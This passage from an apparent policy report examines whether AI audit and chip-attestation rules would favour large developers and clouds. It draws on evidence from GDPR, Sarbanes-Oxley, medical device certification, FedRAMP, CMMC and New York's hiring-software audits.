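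Upgrading is hardest on a cloud with a single cluster. Such a cloud might own 1,000 older chips, each of which would have earned another $8,000 in profit before retirement. If a rule stops it from renting them to regulated customers and nobody else wants them, it loses $8 million. A cloud with several generations of chips can move regulated customers to the newest ones and rent the old ones to everyone else. Letting older chips qualify through inspections until they wear out would reduce this advantage.

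Large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon also make their own chips, and each could build in attestation with its own root key, which a small developer can't do. But if Google certified that a Google chip had run a Google model, a regulator would have good reason to want someone else to examine the chip's design first. Nvidia's rivals need the same examination because verifiers may otherwise accept only Nvidia's familiar root key.

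### Dependence on the chipmaker

In December 2025, Nvidia described the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an "opt-in" service. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and many small developers use them. The requirement does not cover the giant American clouds or American neoclouds.

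Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free, and a cloud company could gain from installing it. International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, already faces new American licensing rules for chips sent there. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, called the rules "another hurdle" but said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Attestation could give such a company access to a market that export controls would otherwise close.

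The danger comes from combining the tool with Nvidia's control over scarce chips. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

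A neocloud in that position has little bargaining power. Nvidia decides how many chips it gets, sees who its customers are, and runs the service auditors use to check whether the neocloud's machines are genuine. None of this shows that Nvidia has treated any neocloud unfairly. But if Nvidia withdrew a certificate by mistake, a small cloud could lose its regulated customers within days, while a large cloud company with its own chips could move them to other machines.

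Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design also requires trust in the hardware vendor. They suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware so that people can choose which vendor's signature to trust. But a flaw in any one vendor's system could then expose the model.

### Renting instead of hosting an inspection

For a small developer, attestation can be much cheaper than an ordinary audit. Its main running cost is the slowdown:

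annual cost = annual computing bill × slowdown

If attestation slows computing by 3%, it would cost a start-up that spends $1 million a year on computing about $30,000. The lightest audit in the estimate by Brundage and colleagues costs $300,000, so attestation would be cheaper until the annual computing bill reached $10 million. A leader that spends $40 billion a year would pay $1.2 billion if it attested everything. Because the cost rises in proportion to computing, the largest developers gain no advantage of scale unless their newer chips slow down less.

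The figures for the *Attestable Audits* prototype look much worse, mostly because it used ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Its sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on an unprotected AI chip. It produced fewer than two tokens a second. At those rates, ten million tokens of testing would take one machine 63 days and cost $580, while the unprotected AI chip would take about 14 hours and cost $12.

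Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on AI chips to cost about five times as much as unprotected use, but the later Blackwell results suggest the extra cost could be far smaller. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warned that the computing overhead would restrict such audits to a few critical systems. That no longer seems true for developers with access to new chips, at least for automated tests.

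The prototype tested a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Larger models would cost more per token, but the design could help a small developer that updates its model often. The developer could rerun the tests after each update and publish the new result without negotiating access for another team of auditors. It would also keep its model secret from auditors, which matters to a start-up whose model may be its only valuable asset.

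However, an attested test can't replace all of an audit. It can prove that a model scored 90% on a particular safety test, but someone still has to decide whether the test is any good. It also can't show whether managers ignored a warning from their own staff. It could replace much of the work in the light, repeated checks that a small developer is most likely to face, but deep audits would still need people.

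Small clouds may even have a head start in offering attested services. Tinfoil already runs every model it offers in a sealed environment (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). Anthropic and OpenAI do not advertise such a service. If a law required attested services now, the largest developers would probably have more work to do than Tinfoil, though they could also afford it more easily.

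A small developer may be able to prove that a rule doesn't apply to it with a count of its chips instead of a record of its workloads. If a company's only computing power is 1,000 chips at the speed Epoch AI uses in its cost formula, they could perform only about 3 × 10^25 operations a year, even at full utilization. A model at the 10^26 threshold would therefore take more than three years to train. A company that rents from several clouds has no such fixed total and would need records from each.

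### Earlier systems on PCs and phones

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the competition case against attestation in 2003. Microsoft, Intel and other companies were then planning "trusted computing", in which a chip would let an outside company check a PC's software before sending data to that PC. Anderson argued that dominant software companies would use this to lock in customers. A word processor could encrypt documents so that only approved programs could open them, and a rival would need approval to open the files its customers had created before switching.

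Anderson's argument rested on switching costs. If a law firm can move to an equally good rival program for $50,000 in training and file conversion, its present supplier can charge up to $50,000 more than the rival. If the firm also had to spend $100,000 getting clients' permission to convert their documents, the supplier could charge up to $150,000 more. Anderson also warned that certificates could undermine free software. Anyone could still change the code of a certified program, but the certificate would not cover the changed version. Similarly, an attested audit does not cover a modified model, because changing any of a model's parameters changes its hash.

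Microsoft abandoned most of the plan, and rival programs can still open most office documents. PCs still use the special chip for tasks such as protecting encrypted disks. Windows 11, released in 2021, requires a recent version of the chip, so many working PCs did not qualify for the upgrade. Anderson was too pessimistic about word processors, but the mechanism he identified later appeared in other markets.

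Secure Boot is a related system in which a PC checks signatures itself and refuses to start unapproved software. In 2012, Microsoft began requiring PC makers that wanted Windows 8 certification to turn Secure Boot on and include Microsoft's keys. Developers of Linux, a free operating system, feared that new PCs would no longer start it. But for ordinary PCs, Microsoft's rules also required makers to let owners turn Secure Boot off or add their own keys. Microsoft also signed start-up programs for other organisations, which paid a one-off $99 fee to have their identity verified.

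Developers at the software company Red Hat then worked on a small program called shim. Microsoft signs the program, which contains a Linux distributor's own key, so the distributor can sign its later updates itself. Major versions of Linux have booted on Secure Boot PCs since about 2013. Microsoft and the Linux developers developed these solutions without a ruling from a competition authority.

Linux still depends on Microsoft's decisions. With Windows 10, Microsoft let PC makers decide whether owners could turn off Secure Boot, and some high-security PCs now reject Linux until the owner changes a setting. The Microsoft certificate used for older Linux signatures was due to expire in June 2026, so PCs need its replacement to accept newly signed versions. Microsoft's cooperation has kept the market open, but Linux distributors have no equally convenient alternative if it stops.

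Play Integrity has been harder on Google's rivals. Apps can use this Google service to check whether a phone is genuine and runs a version of Android that Google has certified. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, passes only the most basic check. Some banking and payment apps require a higher one, so they won't run on GrapheneOS even when its security updates are more recent than a certified phone's. Older phones can also fail, because since 2025 the highest check on recent versions of Android has required a security update from the past year.

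As a technical remedy, Android also lets apps check a phone's hardware certificate directly instead of relying on Google's verdict. GrapheneOS publishes the keys that apps need to recognise it, and some apps have added them. But while one signature from Microsoft lets a Linux distributor's system start on almost any PC, GrapheneOS has to persuade each app developer separately, and most of them gain few customers by agreeing. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly over contracts that stopped phone makers from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android, but the decision did not oblige any bank to accept those phones.

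A rule for AI chips could avoid the phone problem by setting out what a certificate must prove and requiring every auditor to accept any chip that meets the standard, whoever makes it. An independent body could keep the list of trusted root keys and hear appeals when a chipmaker withdraws a certificate. Without these measures, a new chipmaker, like GrapheneOS, would have to convince many auditors and customers one at a time, even though its product might be just as secure.

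## Did audit and compliance laws concentrate other markets?

Compliance laws have often cost small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones, but there is little proof that they left markets more concentrated for long. The two best-studied cases are the EU's privacy law, GDPR, and the US accounting law, Sarbanes-Oxley. GDPR shifted business towards Google within days, but most of that shift had disappeared seven months later. Sarbanes-Oxley gave some small companies a reason to stay small and probably discouraged others from listing on the stock market, but neither effect shows that they lost customers to larger rivals.

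### Websites and their suppliers after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect, store and share personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and covers any company that serves people in the EU, wherever the company is. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

A popular website typically relies on a dozen or more outside suppliers to sell its advertising space, count its visitors or host its videos. Most of them receive some personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave websites a reason to use fewer. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded the suppliers of more than 27,000 leading sites throughout 2018, visiting each site as if from France (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022). One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to about 12.5.

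The sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market rose 17%, from 146 to 171.

An index of 146 makes the market look far more competitive than it was, because it counts each Google product as a separate supplier. Google's combined share of links between sites and suppliers rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. The square of that share rises from 829 to 1,018, so Google alone would add almost 190 points to the index. That is a large increase for one week, but the market would still be well below the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration.

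Google gained share in a shrinking market. Its advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2% of the sites, but its competitors lost more. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly.

By the end of 2018, the average site had as many suppliers as before the law, and the overall concentration index was only 0.6% higher. Advertising was the main exception among the large categories, since sites still used 6.3% fewer advertising suppliers and the category was 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery may be less complete than it looks, because use of suppliers had been growing by about 6% a year and the average site might have reached 15 suppliers without the law.

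Weak enforcement may explain part of the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry over these practices until December 2020, and sites may have brought suppliers back once they saw that nobody was being fined. We therefore can't infer from the GDPR's first seven months how long the concentration would have lasted under strict enforcement.

### Why the websites kept Google

Websites' decisions to drop suppliers explain the shift better than the suppliers' own compliance costs do. About three quarters of the cuts came within a couple of days of the deadline, too quickly for higher costs to have driven many suppliers out of business.

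The index rose by the same 25 points among sites with and without consent software, although economists had also expected consent pop-ups to favour well-known companies because users might refuse a long list of unfamiliar ones. Few sites showed users that list.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, propose a more convincing cause. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for a supplier's privacy violation, so a site that can't judge its suppliers' practices has good reason to keep a large one with many lawyers. In Johnson and colleagues' data, concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by 6% among the rest, which fits this explanation. The data also fit the simpler explanation that sites that had to drop a supplier chose the one that earned them least, which was rarely Google.

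Peukert and colleagues followed a broader group of 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and found a much smaller change. Counting each company once, the index rose 16 points, or 1.7%, from 951. Google's overall share rose about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. The company gained 1.4 points in visitor analytics and 0.4 in advertising, both of which depend on personal data, but lost 1.1 points in video and audio players.

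The 17% and 1.7% estimates are less contradictory than they look. The first is the peak on leading sites after a week, while the second is an average over six months that includes many obscure sites. Peukert and colleagues also relied on visits from California, where sites might have shown different trackers than in Europe, although a second dataset with European users confirmed the general fall in the use of suppliers.

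Neither group had a clean comparison. Even sites outside the EU with no European audience cut back, perhaps because running one version everywhere was easier. Piracy sites, which ignore most laws, did not change noticeably, which strengthens the case that the GDPR caused the cuts elsewhere.

### Apps that closed or never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the launch of new ones by 47%.

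The exits would have had little effect on concentration even if the GDPR had caused all of them, because the departing apps had only about 3.3% of total usage. If their users moved to the remaining apps in proportion to those apps' existing shares, an app maker with 30% of the market would end up with about 31%.

The missing launches could matter much more. Launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so a cost that prevented half of all launches also prevented many successful ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps. The figure comes from a long-run model in which the number of apps stays depressed, and it excludes any benefit to users from better privacy.

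According to a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Google's own removals caused most of the exits. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, well before the GDPR took effect. Google was then removing clones, outdated apps and apps without a privacy policy, after ten years without a major clean-up. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

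This criticism seriously weakens the exit figure. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), but a Google purge of badly documented apps would produce the same pattern. However, one of the proposed causes doesn't fit the dates well, because Google didn't require new apps to support a recent version of Android until August 2018, after much of the drop.

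The criticism applies less to the fall in launches, because launches fell by about half in Apple's store too. The fall began well before May 2018 in both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. The GDPR clearly deterred some developers, but probably not half of them. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

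### Small firms paid more for data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on the GDPR's costs by comparing European customers of a large cloud company with similar American firms from 2015 to 2021, leaving out multinationals. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American firms and did 15% less computing.

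The researchers then estimated how much the price of data would have had to rise for firms to make the same cuts. The increase averaged 22%, but it was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

Total costs rose far less, because data is a small part of what firms pay for. For software firms, the calculation is roughly

rise in production cost = rise in cost of information × information's share of spending = 5.3% × 11.8% ≈ 0.6%

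Here "information" means stored data and the computing that uses it. The rise was about 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. If small and large software firms divide their spending in similar proportions, the smallest fifth's disadvantage is about 0.4% of production costs, which a small software firm would notice but probably survive.

These estimates cover costs that vary with the amount of data. They leave out fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, which economic theory suggests are more likely to limit the number of firms. Slides by Jiménez Hernández cite surveys that put total compliance costs at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and over $70 million for large ones. At those costs, a firm with $20 million in annual revenue would pay 8.5% of it, and one with $20 billion would pay 0.35%. The surveys are rough, and a firm with $20 million in revenue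 may well have spent less than the average for its group.

### Section 404 and small listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act resembles an AI audit more closely than anything in the GDPR does, because it requires an outside auditor to examine a company's internal procedures. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the section requires managers to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

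Large companies had to comply from 2004. Smaller companies, those with a public float (the value of the shares that outside investors hold) below $75 million, had their deadline postponed repeatedly, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted most of them from needing the auditor's opinion.

RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees as a share of revenue. The last column shows the 2004 gap between companies that filed a report on their controls and those that did not.

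| Market value of company | Fees in 2003 | 2004, no report | 2004, with report | Gap in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | 0.64% | 0.79% | 1.14% | 0.35 points |
| $75–250 million | 0.29% | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.21 points |
| $250–500 million | 0.18% | 0.26% | 0.40% | 0.14 points |
| $500–700 million | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 points |
| $700 million–1 billion | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.13 points |
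| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.06 points |

The gap was almost six times as large for the smallest companies as for the largest. But the cost was only partly fixed. At these rates, a company with $50 million in revenue would pay an extra $175,000, and a company 100 times as large, with $5 billion, would pay an extra $3 million, or 17 times as much. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* also describes Section 404's costs as substantial, with a significant fixed component.

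The table compares different companies, and those that filed reports may have had more complicated accounts to begin with. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) addresses this problem by comparing companies just above the $75 million line, which had to comply, with similar companies just below it, which did not. Compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, which was the law's purpose. It also imposed real costs, and on net it lowered the market value of small companies.

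Share prices reflect both what investors expect to gain from better accounts and what the company pays for them. Investors in these small companies therefore seem to have thought the checks cost more than they were worth. The result applies to companies near the threshold in the law's early years, when they and their auditors were still learning what it required.

### Staying below $75 million

Some companies avoided Section 404 by keeping their public float below the exemption threshold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and announced more bad news. The last two actions lower the float without shrinking the business.

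American companies behaved like the French firms that stopped at 49 employees, but the effect was smaller and did not last. They clustered modestly below $75 million between 2003 and 2009 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. Audits had become less burdensome by then, partly because regulators began letting auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls in 2007. Because keeping a share price down is also costly, modest clustering doesn't prove that the rule was cheap.

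*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates the total burden of American disclosure and governance rules from how companies cluster below several such thresholds. For the median listed company, the burden was 4.1% of market value, or about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. The rules did more to keep private companies off the stock market than to make listed ones leave. But they explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies, which many people had blamed on Sarbanes-Oxley.

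A company that stays private can still compete for the same customers, though it may grow more slowly if it has a harder time raising money. None of these studies shows that Section 404 increased large companies' share of sales in their industries.

### What investors gained from the audits

Exempting small companies also had costs. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls worked and left the problems unfixed, which lowered their operating performance by an estimated $719 million.

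This seems to contradict Iliev's finding that compliance made small companies less valuable, but the two studies cover different years and costs. Iliev measured how the market valued the whole section when compliance was most expensive. Ge and colleagues looked only at the auditor's part, in later years when it cost less, and they counted savings in fees but not in staff time. The auditor's opinion may well have been a poor value at first and become a fair one as the process settled down, a change that a review based on the first two years would have missed.

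Financial reporting also generally improved after 2002, but researchers have had trouble showing how much of the improvement the act caused, because new stock exchange rules and the shock of the frauds also pushed companies to report better.

### Regulation across the whole economy

Two studies cover more than one law and reach quite different conclusions about size. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) combined records of jobs at American workplaces with descriptions of what each job involves. They estimated that compliance work made up about 1.3% of the average firm's wage bill between 2002 and 2014.

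That share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then declined. A likely reason is that many American rules exempt very small firms, while very large ones can spread compliance work over more sales. Firms in the middle have lost the exemptions but don't yet have the scale. The estimate covers only wages, so it leaves out fees to outside auditors and lawyers, on whom small firms may rely more. It also excludes firms that never opened because of the rules.

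In *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023), Singla used machine learning to estimate compliance costs from the text of American regulations issued between 1970 and 2018. When an industry's regulatory costs rose, its small firms lost sales, jobs and profits, and its large firms gained. Singla attributes 31–37% of the rise in market power to increased regulation.

This is the strongest economy-wide evidence for entrenchment, and it matches Salop and Scheffman's argument that a leader can profit from a rule that burdens everyone. But industries differ in many ways besides regulation. Technology can make an industry both more concentrated and more regulated, as it has in banking, and a text-based estimate of costs won't always separate the effect of technology from that of regulation. The estimate also pools thousands of rules, from emissions limits to food labels, so it can't isolate the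 effect of an audit requirement.

Both results can be right. Small firms might spend a smaller share of their wages on compliance than medium-sized ones and still lose sales to large competitors, for instance if customers prefer a supplier they expect to stay out of legal trouble. The websites that kept Google behaved much like these customers.

### Which findings fit which AI rules

The GDPR applied to more than 20 million firms and had no minimum size, according to Jiménez Hernández. Section 404 applied to thousands of listed companies. The Illinois audit rule will probably cover five to ten developers, all with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so none of them resemble the firms that struggled most under the earlier laws.

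The fee data do help show how the burden of the Illinois rule would depend on the depth of the audit. If a newly covered developer with $500 million in revenue paid the same extra 0.06% of revenue as the largest listed companies, it would pay $300,000, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a light audit. If a deep audit cost it $5 million a year, it would pay 1% of revenue, almost three times the extra share that the smallest listed companies paid in fees, though the $5 million includes staff time, which the fee data leave out.

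A developer that has just crossed the Illinois threshold resembles the mid-sized firms that Trebbi and colleagues describe. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold would put more developers in that position.

Ewens and colleagues' finding that rules can keep companies out without driving existing ones away also applies to AI. Counting only the frontier developers that closed after 2028 would miss a start-up that decided never to train a frontier model. The stock market percentages should not be applied to AI, however. At 4.1% of market value, a start-up worth $5 billion would face a burden of $205 million, far more than any estimate for an AI audit.

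The app evidence applies best to small companies in Europe that build AI products for regulated uses, such as medical software. Like app developers, these companies are numerous and have little money, and nobody knows which will succeed. The cost of setting up a first quality system could stop such a company before it has any customers, but an audit fee is unlikely to stop a frontier developer.

Google's gain is most relevant where customers share the legal risk. The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that use high-risk systems as well as on those that make them. A bank choosing software to score loan applicants may prefer a large supplier for the same reason websites kept Google, even if a smaller supplier has an equally good product and the right documents. A certificate could counter this preference if it also protected the bank from liability, but it would help less if the bank remained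 fully responsible. The Illinois audit rule puts no such duty on customers, so it should not push them towards the leaders in this way.

Suppliers to audited developers could have the same problem. An auditor may ask a developer about the firms that provide its data, test its models or rent it computing power, and dropping a small supplier could be easier than documenting it. Johnson and colleagues also found that concentration rose by 57% between May and the end of 2018 among firms selling privacy compliance tools to websites, but few sites used such tools, so the figure is not very reliable.

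Fines based on worldwide revenue can also give companies with little business in Europe a reason to be very cautious or to leave. A company that earns $10 billion worldwide but only $100 million in Europe risks a GDPR fine of up to $400 million. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with mostly European visitors. The EU AI Act's fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, so an American or Chinese developer with few European customers might keep its next model out of Europe. That would leave the companies already established there with less competition. Illinois's fines are far too small to have that effect.

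Low fines also make the Illinois rule unlikely to help or harm competition much. The websites brought back most of their suppliers when no penalties came, and a developer that expects weak enforcement can buy a modest audit and change little else. The Section 404 record would become a better guide if legislators lowered the thresholds or made the audits much more thorough. California's Assure Act would partly do both.

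## How have public and private certification schemes affected entry?

Certification has kept new firms out of some markets and helped them enter others. The strongest evidence that it can keep firms out comes from American medical devices, where entry rose sharply after the government loosened its approval rules. But more new sellers joined eBay for a few months after it made its seller badge harder to earn, and encryption certificates spread across the web once a non-profit gave them away. Whether firms need certification to sell probably matters more than whether a public or a private body runs the scheme. A company generally can't sell a risky medical device without approval, whereas anyone can sell on eBay without a badge.

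### Looser rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a low-risk Class I device registers its factory, pays a small fee and completes the process in less than a month. The maker of a moderate-risk Class II device has to show that the device is similar to one already on the market. A high-risk Class III device needs clinical trials. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) cites average costs of $24 million for the Class II process and $75 million for Class III. Those figures come from a 2010 survey of manufacturers, who have an interest in high estimates.

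The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class. Manufacturers find the timing hard to predict (the agency worked on contact lenses for about ten years before announcing a decision), so these moves work almost like an experiment. Rogers compared the devices that moved with several groups that did not, and found similar trends in all of them before the moves.

| Change | Firms new to medical devices | Firms that already made other devices | Patent filings | Price of procedures using the device |
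|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Entry rose tenfold | Entry quadrupled | Up 200% | No measurable change |
| Class II to Class I | Entry up 200% | No change | Up 40% | Down 25% |

The first row is more useful for AI audits because the FDA replaced a heavy check with a lighter one instead of abolishing it. New firms responded much more strongly than experienced ones. The tenfold increase may still be small in absolute terms, for example from one new firm entering a market every ten years to one a year.

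Experience with the regulator is part of an established firm's advantage. In an example Rogers builds from the estimates, a first-time applicant waits two years for approval, while a firm that has been through the process once waits one year. Rogers cites a cost of $1.3 million for each month of delay to a Class III device, so the newcomer's extra year would cost $15.6 million.

Deaths and serious injuries did not rise significantly under the looser rules. Reports of harm fell for devices that moved from Class II to Class I. Their makers had more reason to fear lawsuits because they had lost a legal protection that came with FDA clearance. Safety improved most at large firms, probably because a small firm can go bankrupt and leave most of a huge judgment unpaid. Lawsuits would therefore be a weak substitute for audits if an AI model could cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

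The FDA also had years of safety records for the devices it moved. Regulators have no such record for a frontier model before its release, so these results don't show that lighter checks on it would be safe.

### Going first

A company with a new kind of device also has to wait while the regulator works out how to assess it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first firm to bring a type of high-risk device to market spent 34% longer in approval than the firms that followed. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first firm and 21 for the others. That delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, which fits the idea that they could least afford the added cost.

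The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in approving medical devices, and clear instructions mattered more. For nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, once the FDA had published what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

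This pattern could help challengers in AI. The largest developers will be the first to undergo compulsory audits in Illinois, so they and their auditors will have to work out what a good audit looks like. If auditors publish their methods, a start-up that crosses the threshold in 2030 will know from the start what to prepare for. If the methods stay confidential, the leaders will keep what they learned to themselves, much as experienced device makers did.

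### Too few certifiers in Europe

The EU tightened its medical device rules after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that its certifier had not approved. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in 2021, requires stronger clinical evidence. It also made the private certifiers, called notified bodies, qualify again under stricter rules.

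Certifiers, known as notified bodies, took a median of 1,022 days to requalify under the EU's medical device rules, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of those rules. In the first years, too few had qualified to handle both new devices and the many older ones that needed new certificates, so legislators had to postpone the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028. By October 2025, 51 notified bodies had qualified, and capacity was back to about its former level.

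Certificates covering both the product and the company's quality system still took 13 to 24 months in most cases. Manufacturers and certifiers were each responsible for about half of that time. More than half of the certifiers surveyed said that at least three quarters of the clinical reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Adding certifiers would not have fixed that part of the delay. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of the rules for medical software, likewise lists a lack of regulatory knowledge as an obstacle for start-ups.

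Small medical device manufacturers did not clearly wait longer than large ones. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) draws on an industry survey in which small firms waited a median of three months for the review of a device's technical file to begin, while large firms waited six. The review itself took 14.3 months for small firms and 13.7 for large ones. But a large firm has other products to sell during the wait, so the same delay does it less harm.

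Costs were more uneven. For one common quality-system certificate, manufacturers reported spending an average of €883,000 on their most recent one, including staff time and documentation. Certifiers reported an average fee of €49,000, about 6% of that amount. Large manufacturers spent 2.65 times as much as small and medium-sized ones. At that ratio, a smaller firm with a tenth of a large firm's revenue would spend almost four times as large a share of its revenue. The Commission could not compare spending with actual revenue, or tell whether large firms spent more because of their size or because their products were riskier.

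A discount on the certifier's fee would therefore save a small company little, but fewer repeat reviews might save more. Team-NB (2026), the certifiers' association, objects to a rule that requires its members to sample devices for review every year. A company with one product must repeat that review each time, even when almost nothing has changed, while a company with fifty products can spread the sampling across them. This complaint is more credible than most because the association's members earn money from the reviews. A start-up with a single AI model would be in much the same position as the one-product company.

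It is much harder to say whether the MDR reduced entry. The news article *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU's IVDR and MDR compliance* (Law, 2025) describes a survey of 138 device makers by the trade association MedTech Europe. The choice of the EU for first product launches had fallen by 33% among large manufacturers and 19% among small and medium-sized ones. Large firms may have shifted more because they already had staff and customers in the United States. The firms chose whether to respond and had an interest in lighter rules.

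The Commission could not count the devices on sale in the EU, so it could not estimate how many the MDR had removed from the market. Azamatov and colleagues note that the industry became more concentrated as the rules grew stricter, but they found no study that separates the effect of regulation from the effects of other causes. Consolidation began before the MDR, partly because hospitals like to buy equipment, software and servicing from one supplier.

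From February 2027, certifiers will face a time limit for each stage of an assessment: 30 days to review the application, 120 for the quality-system audit, 90 for the technical file and 20 for the decision. These add up to 260 days if the stages run back to back, though the rules allow a limited number of pauses. From 2028, every certifier must also publish its median time and cost, which will give researchers figures that don't depend on complaints from the industry.

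### Selling to the US government

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, is the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services. A private assessor tests the service, and officials review the results. Until 2025, a company also generally needed a federal agency to sponsor its application. An established supplier could ask an agency it already served, but a newcomer often had no federal customers and could not easily win one without approval.

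GAO reported in 2024 that estimates of the cost of FedRAMP approval ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. FedRAMP approved fewer than 400 services in its first 13 years, a small fraction of the cloud services that businesses could buy. Many companies without approval may not have wanted federal customers, so the number alone doesn't show how many the scheme deterred.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a faster route called 20x. For the first trial, it dropped the sponsor requirement and replaced much of the written documentation with automated evidence, such as continuous checks that stored data is encrypted. Officials approved about a dozen services in that trial, some within weeks.

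By the summer of 2025, FedRAMP had approved 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total. Nearly all of them used the older route, where officials had cut the final review from about a year to about five weeks. Most of the increase came from clearing a queue, and 20x, the automated route, was too new to explain it. The 2025 figures covered approvals and waiting times, not costs, and the first companies to try 20x were volunteers who probably found automation easier than most companies would.

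Some companies avoid the certification process by running their software on another company's approved platform. Palantir, a large defence and data company, sells access to one called FedStart, which Anthropic joined in 2025. This can save a start-up a lot of time and money, but the start-up then depends on a bigger company that may also be a competitor.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a similar scheme for defence contractors. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information have to meet its second level, and most need a private assessor's certificate every three years. The Department of Defense estimated that the assessment and the yearly paperwork in between would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Because this cost is almost fixed, it equals 1.7% of annual revenue for a company with $2 million in sales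 but 0.02% for one with $200 million. The estimate excludes the security measures themselves, because earlier contracts already required them.

The department expected about 77,000 companies to need the certificate, roughly three quarters of them small. In late 2025 there were fewer than 100 authorised assessment companies. If there were 90, each would have to assess about 285 contractors a year, more than one every working day. The government planned to phase in the requirement over several years, and the main wave of outside assessments was due to start in November 2026, so it is too early to know how many suppliers will leave.

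GAO found that the number of small businesses with defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, although the money going to small businesses rose. No contract in those years required a CMMC certificate. A study that only compared the number of suppliers before and after CMMC began would therefore probably attribute to it a decline that was already under way.

### New York's audits of hiring software

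Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use AI software to screen candidates for a job or promotion to have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and racial group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If the software selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, the first group's ratio is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

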